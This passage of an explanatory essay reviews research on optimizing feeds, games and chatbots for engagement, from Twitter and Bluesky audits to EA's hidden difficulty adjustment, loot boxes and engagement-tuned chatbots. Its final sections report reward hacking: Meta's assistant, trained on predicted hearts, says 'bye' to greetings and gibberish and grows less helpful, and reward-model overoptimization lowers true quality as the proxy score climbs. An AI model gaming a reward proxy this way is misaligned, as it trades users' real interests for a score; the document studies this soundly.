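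The gap is so large because a pick counts as one whether the user is mildly amused or delighted. Users in the model already pick an item about 84% of the time when offered two popular ones, so niche items can raise a fan's engagement by at most 16 percentage points, however much pleasure they give. The size of the gain depends on an extreme assumption about that pleasure. If 1% of users love niche items, each niche item is worth 99 to them on average, while a popular item is worth 1. The direction of the result is more believable than the 53.4% figure. The result resembles what happened with the story generator, which wrote only space adventures because they scored slightly higher on average.

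### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter to find out whether a real ranking system gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each person and covered the page so that the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

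Comparing the feeds within each person helps separate the algorithm's influence from the person's own choices. If someone follows a lot of angry accounts, both feeds will contain angry tweets. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed typically vary:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
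|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | Not applicable | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm chose also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. Readers felt happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the rise in happiness but thought the other three emotions would fall, reasoning that companies test their algorithms for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back.

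Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, although the difference was small for a system that keeps people on the site much longer. But they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen without it. One explanation is that people reply to tweets that infuriate them, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted to see. They scored each participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement feed did, but about as much towards the other side.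 People who choose their own feed may choose to see fewer tweets from opponents but still enjoy seeing attacks on them.

That side effect may be avoidable. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead favoured the less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without readers seeing more tweets from their own side. The pool also had only twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each person's feeds at a single point in time.

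Newer evidence suggests that the mismatch extends beyond what people say about single tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to reach their algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the researchers attribute this to people seeking out content that fits their values but reacting to content that offends them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set up feeds according to their own values, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026)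 also distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed would put first.

These studies measure what people value or say they want, which is still different from what they find fun. Someone may think a feed should contain serious news but enjoy celebrity gossip more.

### Testing enjoyment directly

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 US users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and asked about their enjoyment. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the big platforms do, and the second was chronological. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to the accounts that engagement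 ranking usually amplifies, such as people who post extremely often.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content most, by as much as 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The post-election increase for political posts alone was 57.3%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

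The engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with the toxic or divisive posts it favoured. Kellogg Insight attributes this to a "massive asymmetry", in which a small group of extreme users both writes and responds to most of this material. A ranking that learns from total engagement then shows everybody what that group reacts to. This differs from the problem in the two-selves model, where a person's clicks misrepresent their own wishes, because on Bluesky some people's clicks determined what others saw.

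The finding on enjoyment is somewhat tentative because Bluesky's users lean left, the study covered an unusually heated period, and a feed that researchers built may hold attention less well than one a large company has refined for years. Two other field experiments had more mixed results.

Stalinski, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, reports that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced the time people spent there. Some moved to other social networks. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity. A platform that reduces toxicity may therefore lose users' time to competitors, which gives it a commercial reason to leave the posts up even if most people would prefer them removed.

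*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users over six months. Some promoted posts likely to appeal across political divides, and one added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased it on X by 19 seconds. They also made users slightly less hostile to political opponents, but users reported somewhat more negative experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change.

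The lack of an effect on well-being is typical. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. One platform reduced unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found general well-being very hard to raise, and advised that "a narrow scope works." A failure to improve well-being is therefore weak evidence about whether people enjoyed a particular evening on the site.

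### The cost of steering a feed

If an algorithm learns from behaviour, people could try to teach it by ignoring what they do not want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates the burden this places on them. In the model, a person's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm is designed to maximize the total time they spend.

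One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the singer keeps them listening for 40 minutes on average and calm music for 20. If they accept the singer every time, an algorithm that maximizes listening time will offer nothing else. Calm music yields more listening time on average only if they turn the singer down more than half the time. If enough other people share their taste, the algorithm may offer calm music from the start. If most listeners prefer the singer, the person has to signal their own taste by refusing, and goes without music each time.

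Let *r*ₐ be the reward from the tempting item and *r*ᵦ the larger reward from the one the person really wants. Refusing gives up *r*ₐ now in return for *r*ᵦ later. If the person gives each future recommendation a weight of *γ* relative to the one before it, refusing pays when *γr*ᵦ is greater than *r*ₐ. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the person is planning for. It has to exceed

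$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If the singer is worth 8 and calm music 10, the person has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, they have to look more than 20 ahead, because each later improvement is smaller. Anyone who looks less far ahead does better in the moment by accepting the singer, which teaches the algorithm to keep making that recommendation. The people who most need to steer the algorithm may be the least able to, because part of their problem is that they act on short-term rewards.

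A button that signals disinterest reduces the burden by letting users communicate their taste without refusing every tempting item. Pressing it has to have some downside for the user, if only the effort of an extra click. If that downside is 1 in the example where the singer is worth 8, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

On real platforms, usually no more than a few percent of users use such controls, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An internal document from Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, reported that only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when the setting was on by default. Defaults apparently affect the use of a setting far more than preferences do, so low use of a control is poor evidence that people are content.

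Even when few people use controls, their choices can help everyone else. When Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike, and used those predictions in ranking, ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%. Some people also seek out more control. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that MySky, a Bluesky feed whose ranking users can adjust, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026.

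### From feeds to games

Some of this evidence applies only to social media. Much of the harm in the Twitter and Bluesky studies was anger between political groups, which has no close equivalent in a puzzle game. Players also often can't skip one part of a game and keep the rest, as users can with posts in a feed. Someone who loves a game's puzzles but dislikes its daily tasks may be unable to skip the tasks without losing progress in the puzzles, which makes it even harder to steer the designer's algorithm by withholding engagement.

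Session length is still ambiguous in games. A player may finish ten levels in a row because each one was interesting, or because the next one always started before they had decided to stop. Short tests are also still a problem, because a studio that compares two versions of a game for a week could choose the one that players will tire of sooner. And if a small group of devoted players produces most of the minutes, a generator trained on total playing time will learn their taste, just as Bluesky's engagement feed learned from its most active users.

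A generator also has more freedom than a feed, which can only choose among existing posts. Suppose a studio has a fixed library of levels, the most moreish of which has a *p* of 0.5, and the other values are as in the first row of the earlier table. A system that picks levels to lengthen sessions can reach at most 6 levels per session, and players still get a utility of 4. A generator can keep making new levels until *p* reaches 5/6, where players complete 10 levels per session and get a net utility of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that it would stretch their party metaphor to imagine a host who could "bioengineer chips" to maximize consumption. They were describing a platform that chooses from a huge pool of existing content, but the phrase fits a generator better.

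Feeds and generators differ only in degree, because feeds also affect what people create. Milli and colleagues point out that creators may learn to write what the algorithm rewards, eventually filling even the chronological feed with it. But human creators adapt slowly and have their own tastes, while a generator can revise thousands of game levels overnight in direct response to the reward.

The same freedom could benefit players. A generator could make levels for the 1% of players whose taste no existing game serves, or keep a good game interesting for longer, which would raise *q*. Training on session length would reward these improvements, but it would equally reward easier changes that lengthen sessions by the same amount. An AI agent with control over a whole game needs only a few lines of code to add a countdown that starts the next level automatically, but it needs new ideas to make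 the twentieth level as interesting as the first.

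## How do games tuned on player behaviour drift towards compulsion?

Studios regularly choose between changes like an automatic countdown and a better twentieth level. Many test each change on some of their players and keep it if more people come back or spend money. A game can drift towards compulsion this way without anyone intending it.

### How studios tune a live game

Online games keep records, called telemetry, of which levels a player tried, whether they won, what they bought and when they next opened the game. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) draws on records of 79 million rounds from 330,000 players of one puzzle game.

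Studios use telemetry to predict churn by looking at what past players were doing before they went, say, seven days without playing. A simple model gives each piece of information a weight, adds everything up to get a total *z*, and converts it to a probability:

$$P(\text{player quits}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose *z* starts at −3 and rises by 0.5 for each consecutive loss. A player who has just won has about a 5% chance of quitting, and one who has lost three times in a row has about an 18% chance.

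Knowing which players are likely to leave helps only if the studio can change something. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide for studios, suggests starting from how players spend their time. If they mostly solve puzzles, the studio can adjust the difficulty to make them feel competent. If they rarely visit the shop, it can "create monetization need and desire" and use pop-ups to draw their attention to it. The first suggestion may make the game more fun. The second is meant to increase sales, but a studio would test both in the same way.

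Studios usually test changes with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen players different versions of the game and compares what they do. Suppose 4.0% of players normally return on day seven. New levels that took three designers a month raise this to 4.3%, and a daily streak that took one programmer an afternoon raises it to 5.0%. The studio keeps the streak and looks for more ideas like it, even if many of the returning players open the game only to protect their streaks. After a year of such decisions, the game may have many more features that bring players back, while its levels have barely changed.

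### Adjusting difficulty to keep people playing

Electronic Arts (EA), a large American games company, has published a system that automates part of this process. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe its use in a mobile game in which players swap coloured pieces to line up three matching ones. The game has more than 200 levels, and players must win each one to unlock the next.

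The system describes a player's position by the level, *k*, and the number of the attempt, *t*. At each position, *w* is the chance of winning, and *c*ᵂ and *c*ᴸ are the chances that the player quits after a win or a loss. The number of rounds the player can be expected to play from that point on is

$$R_{k,t} = 1 + w_{k,t}(1-c^W_{k,t})R_{k+1,1} + (1-w_{k,t})(1-c^L_{k,t})R_{k,t+1}$$

The 1 counts the current round. The next term covers players who win and go on to the first attempt at the next level, and the last term covers those who lose and try again. The program starts at the end of the game, where no rounds remain, and works backwards, choosing at each position the win rate that gives the largest *R*.

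The best win rate is almost always the highest or the lowest one available, because *R* changes in a straight line as *w* changes. The choice depends on whether a win or a loss leads to more future rounds. In this made-up example, a player who wins can expect 20 more rounds if they stay, and one who loses can expect 21 because they still have to pass the current level:

| | Second attempt | Tenth attempt |
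|---|---|---|
| Chance of quitting after a win | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of quitting after a loss | 3% | 10% |
| Expected future rounds after a win | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Expected future rounds after a loss | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Difficulty that maximizes rounds | Hardest | Easiest |

The system would give this player hard boards at first and easy ones once they were likely to give up. Some people enjoy winning after a struggle, so the player may have fun. But the calculation would be the same if they hated the struggle and put up with it. On the game's final level, the formula always selects the lowest win rate, because a player who wins has nothing left to play. Xue and colleagues chose to maximize rounds partly to stop the system from rushing people to the end with levels that were too easy.

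EA controlled the difficulty by choosing how the pieces were arranged at the start of a round. On one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest of 100 arrangements and 15% with the hardest. The researchers wanted the adjustment to be invisible because players feel less accomplished when they notice they are getting help. Hiding it also prevents players from knowing when the system has given them a board they will probably lose.

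In A/B tests lasting several months, the system increased rounds played by 4.4% to 7.9% and playing time by 4.4% to 9.0%, compared with random arrangements. Revenue did not change significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the players the system kept from leaving were unlikely to spend much anyway. The tests did not measure enjoyment, so they can't show whether the extra rounds were as enjoyable as the others.

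### When an easier game earns more

Ascarza and colleagues studied a similar system in another company's puzzle game, but this one only made the game easier. It applied to players who had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The less they had played, the more often it placed pieces of the same colour together on their boards.

On the first day, the treated players won 51% of their rounds, compared with 37% in the control group, and passed almost twice as many new levels. The share who returned the next day rose from 29.5% to 32.2%. Over 30 days, they played about ten more rounds each, and engagement rose by about 20% overall.

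They also spent more money. The company had expected people to pay more when the game was harder, because they could buy extras to help them win. In each round, people with easier boards were less likely to use an extra. But they played more rounds, and they were more willing to pay at "gates". After level 40, and every 20 levels after that, players had to wait five days or pay about $1 to continue. The chance of paying real money in a round at a gate rose from 0.105% to about 0.124%.

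Here, a retention goal led a company to make its game less frustrating, but part of the extra revenue came from people paying to avoid a wait that the company had built in. Ascarza and colleagues found that players were especially likely to quit, and to spend, at gates. Among the first 100 levels, harder ones had more spending and more quitting. A system that maximized this week's revenue might therefore make the game harder, while one that maximized next month's retention might make it easier.

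### Choosing opponents to stop people quitting

In a game between two people, one player's win is the other's loss, so a studio cannot make the game easier for everyone. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer fair matches. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed engagement-optimized matchmaking, which pairs players to minimize predicted quitting instead. The method estimates each player's chance of quitting after each possible match, then finds the set of pairs for which these chances add up to the lowest total.

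The researchers found that the risk of quitting in one of EA's games depended on a player's last three results. Here are four cases, with the oldest result first:

| Last three results | Share who then stopped playing for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose four people are waiting for a match. Two are strong players who have each lost their last two matches, and two are weak players who have each won their last two. Strong players beat weak ones 80% of the time, and there are no draws.

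Fair matching pairs the two strong players with each other and the two weak players with each other. One strong player then has a win after two losses (a 2.7% chance of quitting) and the other has three losses (5.1%). One weak player has three wins (3.7%) and the other has a loss after two wins (4.9%). These chances add up to 16.4%, or 164 people quitting for every 1,000 groups of four.

If each strong player faces a weak one instead, the expected figures are

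$$\text{strong: } 0.8(2.7) + 0.2(5.1) = 3.18\% \qquad \text{weak: } 0.8(4.9) + 0.2(3.7) = 4.66\%$$

The total for the two matches falls to 15.7%, or 157 people per 1,000 groups, so engagement-optimized matchmaking would choose the unfair matches. The strong players probably end their losing streaks, while the weak players each have an 80% chance of losing and are slightly more likely to quit than after a fair match. The total doesn't show this difference because it only measures how many people stay.

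Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on 36.9 million real matches. In pools of 200 to 500 players, it kept an average of 0.7% more people playing over the next eight hours than skill matching did, but in pools of 100 it kept slightly fewer. They calculated that a 0.7% gain repeated over 20 rounds would compound to 15%. The same method could maximize playing time or spending if only the prediction model were changed.

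*Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, a later paper by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, proves that the total benefit of clever matching is finite, contrary to the earlier suggestion that it would keep compounding. The paper treats matchmaking as a sequence of decisions, because each loss changes whom the system should pair next. In an example from its online appendix, players have a 20% chance of quitting after two losses in a row. A strong player who has just lost would have a 10% chance of quitting after facing an equal, but only 4% after facing a weaker opponent who loses 80% of the time. If the weaker player won their previous match, they will not quit immediately, but they will then need an easier match.

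INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports that a study's optimal matchmaking policy increased engagement by 4% to 6% over skill matching in an analysis of 5.4 million online chess matches. In the study's model, selling advantages can also increase engagement when most players are weak, because it changes who wins. People may still resent losing to someone who paid, but a count of active players would reflect that resentment only if they left.

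### Fair matches in live games

Experiments with real players give more support to fairness. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes a test in the shooting game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, in which the company loosened the rules that group players of similar skill for half of the players in North America. After a month, the most skilled tenth of players were more likely to return within 14 days, but the other 90% were less likely to. Players in most skill groups were also more likely to quit mid-match, and one-sided matches became more common for everyone.

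Tightening the rules had the opposite effect. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse experience, so Activision did not make the change permanent. The company was weighing one group of players against another, and it could not have made that choice from a single retention figure.

Two other studies of live team games point the same way. After a matchmaking system has gathered ten players, *CUPID* (2024) rearranges their teams and positions to make the match more even and to give people roles they like. This reduced the rate at which players cancelled while waiting by 9.77%, and more of them carried on playing afterwards. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CHAMP*, extended the system to more kinds of matches. If *ŷ* is one team's predicted chance of winning, the fairness score is

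$$s = 1 - 2\,|\hat{y} - 0.5|$$

An even match scores 1, and a match that one team has a 70% chance of winning scores 0.6. In live tests, the new system reduced a measure of early one-sidedness by up to 20.73% among the least skilled players.

These findings show that a studio can improve retention by making matches fairer. Where that works, trying to keep players and trying to give them a good match lead to the same decision. The findings do not rule out the gains predicted by Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, since a system that uses players' recent results might do better than one that only matches skill.

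### Features that bring people back

Other features give players a reason to return that has little to do with how good the next round will be. Gambling machines show how strong such reasons can become. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. Regular gamblers described a "zone" in which they lost track of time, money and themselves. They often played to stay in the zone rather than to win, and some found a big win irritating because it interrupted them.

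Schüll traces the zone partly to the machines' design. Each bet takes a few seconds, the next can follow immediately, and frequent small payouts keep the money from running out too quickly. The industry measured its success by "time on device", or session length. The zone resembles flow, and many people enjoy being absorbed in a game, but Schüll's gamblers often wanted to stop and could not.

Many video games use variable rewards, which are prizes that arrive after an unpredictable number of attempts. If every tenth chest contains a prize, a player who has just collected one knows the next nine will be empty and can stop. If each chest has a one-in-ten chance of containing a prize, the next one could always have one, and a run of empty chests does not show that the prizes have ended. Surprise can also be fun, so the technique is not harmful in itself.

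Near misses provide clearer evidence of people wanting something more while liking it less. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) had people play a simple slot machine. Players found near misses less pleasant than clear misses, but wanted to play more after them. Larche, Musielak and Dixon (2017) found something similar in *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*. Players who narrowly failed a level were more frustrated than those who failed by a lot, yet had a stronger urge to continue. Both laboratory studies measured feelings in the moment, so they don't show how often near misses bring people back the next day. A difficulty system that maximizes rounds played could still learn to produce near misses if it controlled how close each loss was.

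Streaks and timed offers threaten players with a loss. A player with a long streak has more to lose by missing a day, and an offer that is about to expire leaves less time to consider whether to take it. Waiting can also bring people back. In the game studied by Ascarza and colleagues, players who ran out of lives received a new one every 30 minutes, which gave them a reason to check again soon. Such limits can also help people stop, so the same feature may shorten one session and add another.

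Loot boxes combine several of these techniques. A player pays for a box without knowing what is inside, and the most valuable items are rare. If a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants, getting it costs $200 on average. A player who buys 100 boxes still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not getting it.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more symptoms of problem gambling. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* (Garea, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) combined surveys and found a correlation of about 0.26. Variation in loot box spending therefore corresponds to roughly 7% of the variation in gambling symptoms (0.26 squared). The link is modest across all players, but it could still matter a great deal for those who spend the most.

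The correlation does not show what causes what. Buying loot boxes might lead people to gamble, or people with gambling problems might find loot boxes especially attractive. Impulsive people might be more prone to both. If loot boxes attract people who already have a gambling problem, they could still harm those people by taking their money, but banning loot boxes would not prevent many new cases.

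In *The gamblers of the future?*, Brooks and Clark (2023) surveyed young adults twice, six months apart. Among those who did not gamble at first, the ones who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling by the second survey. This makes it less likely that existing gambling explains the whole link, but impulsiveness could still have led the same people first to loot boxes and then to gambling. An experiment that randomly removed loot boxes for some players would provide better evidence, and game companies already have the means to run one.

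### When gaming becomes a disorder

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines gaming disorder by its effects on a person's life, with no threshold for hours played. It describes a pattern with three features:

- The person has impaired control over gaming, such as when they start, how often they play and when they stop.
- Gaming increasingly takes priority over their other interests and daily activities.
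- They continue or play even more despite negative consequences.

The pattern must seriously impair the person's family life, education, work or another important area, and must normally last at least 12 months. Compulsion as used here is broader, since someone can play more than they would like without such serious consequences.

*Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people had the disorder. The estimate was about 2% for the studies with better sampling methods. Most prevalence studies rely on questionnaires, which can count enthusiastic players who would not meet the WHO's definition in an interview.

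Even 2% of players can have a large effect on total playing time, much as the most active users did on Bluesky's engagement feed. If they play for six hours a day and everyone else plays for 12 minutes, they account for 38% of all minutes played. Adding an hour to their daily play would raise the average as much as adding about 73 seconds to everyone else's. If some of them have lost control over their playing, a system that maximizes minutes is strongly rewarded for making their problem worse.

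### Does retention reflect a good game?

Developers can reply that people return to a game because they like it, and that a studio that annoys its players will lose them. Activision's tests support this. The company says it has no direct measure of fun, but it surveys players, who report less fun where quitting and one-sided matches are more common. The results from Ascarza and colleagues also support it, because people came back more often when the game's company let them win more.

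This reply is strongest for changes to the game itself, such as fairer matches and better levels. It is weaker for streaks, waits and expiring offers, which can bring someone back to a game they no longer enjoy. It also does not cover near misses, which make players both more frustrated and more eager to continue.

A studio could tell the two accounts apart with a few further observations:

| Observation | If people return because they enjoy the game | If people return mainly out of compulsion |
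|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment ratings after a change that improves retention | Rise too | Stay level or fall |
| What players do after a long streak ends | Mostly keep playing | Often stop, and some feel relieved |
| What happens when players set their own time limit | They mostly keep to it, or are glad they extended it | They often exceed it and regret doing so |
| Who accounts for the extra playing time | Many different players, including occasional ones | Mainly heavy players who say they want to cut down |

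No single observation would show whether players keep playing out of enjoyment or compulsion. A player who stops after losing a streak may be disappointed, and heavy players may be enthusiasts. Retention could also rise because some players became happier while others felt trapped, and the average enjoyment score might then stay level.

On the last measure, the easier puzzle game does fairly well, since it brought back people who had been playing little. EA's difficulty system is harder to judge. It kept people playing for longer, but without their ratings the results fit either explanation. The studio that added a daily streak in the earlier example could find out more easily than most, by removing the streak for a random half of the players who have one and seeing who still opens the game.

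### What the law restricts

The law has mainly addressed how games take people's money, especially children's. In cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over designs that led players to make purchases they did not want, and another $275 million over children's privacy. In January 2025, the company behind Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices, and on 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed stricter rules in the Digital Fairness Act. These would ban sales of loot boxes and pay-to-win items to under-18s and make games show the real-money price of their virtual currencies, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). They would also require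 an off switch for addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on a final text, and it is unclear how many games would count as aimed at minors. Two European trade bodies object to the proposed limits on loot boxes, virtual currencies and retention mechanics, and say the law would mean "game over for the European games industry" (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026).

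## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' reactions?

Chatbots are the best available evidence of what happens when a model that generates entertainment is trained on users' live reactions. People use them for role-play, jokes and companionship, and almost everything a user experiences is text that the model writes on the spot, so this training can change every sentence. Loot boxes and streaks are features that a studio adds to a game, and a regulator can name and restrict them, but chatbots have few such features.

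### Rewarding the next message

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging without paying anyone to rate their replies. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model on logs of what users did after each reply.

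One version counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another if the user did not press the button to replace it. At each turn the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

The company gave new users different versions for 30 days and compared each with a chatbot that had no reward model:

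| A reply counts as good if the user | Change in conversation length | Change in day-thirty retention |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Does not ask for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users normally returned on day thirty, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to about 13%. The reward for continuing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. This may be because people will answer a question at the end of a dull reply, but ask for a replacement only when a reply disappoints them.

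Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. They did not test whether users enjoyed the new versions more. The app did ask for star ratings, but 84% were the maximum four stars, so they did little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. A reward model trained to predict ratings of three stars or more lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on length. Avoiding bad replies therefore seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones.

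Choosing from four replies is also a weak form of optimization, because the chatbot could already have written any of them. Training the chatbot on the reward can lead it to write replies it would almost never have written before.

### Why Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general-purpose assistant, Meta AI, on heart reactions. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and about one reply in a thousand receives one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely linked to retention. A 10-percentage-point higher share of replies with hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that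 earning more hearts would bring more people back.

The reward model learned to predict hearts from a million replies. It looked very reliable at first, when it was tested on ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained to score well on it. Across those versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three received rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed:

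| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users, compared with weight 0 | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The farewells came from how people use hearts. People often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The pleasant conversation probably led to both the heart and the goodbye, but the reward model learned only that the two went together, so it gave farewells high scores even when nobody was leaving.

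Training on those scores had odd results. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish and the version with the highest weight on hearts said "Bye!" turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

The extra farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Hearts rose by 28%, or about 280 per million replies, while replies containing "bye" rose by about 20,800 per million. If those replies were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they would add only about 21 hearts. Most of the gain probably came from tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and some of those users may well have enjoyed the conversations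 more. But the replies became less helpful, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

Chai's reward favoured replies that kept a conversation going, while Meta's reward favoured replies that ended it. Whether training on reactions makes a product harder to leave therefore depends partly on when people tend to react.

### The over-optimization curve

The researchers noticed repeated goodbyes when hearts had a weight of 0.3, but not when the weight was 0.1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied this kind of change in 2022 by measuring how quality rises and falls as a model is optimized more strongly for a reward.

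Doing this with people would have required a huge number of ratings, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score, called the gold score, as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between paired answers. Then they optimized a chatbot for a small model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

They measured the amount of optimization by how far the chatbot's behaviour had moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if every reply is exactly as likely as before and grows as the probabilities change. For choosing the best of *n* replies, it equals

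$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score, *R*, follows one of two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{reinforcement learning}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here *α* reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly the small model's errors pull it back down. With made-up values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, best-of-*n* sampling gives:

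| Replies to choose from | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks when *d* equals *α*/(2*β*), which is 2 here, but the small model's score keeps rising after that. A developer who watched only that score would prefer choosing from 60,000 replies, even though the result is barely better than choosing from four. The researchers settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

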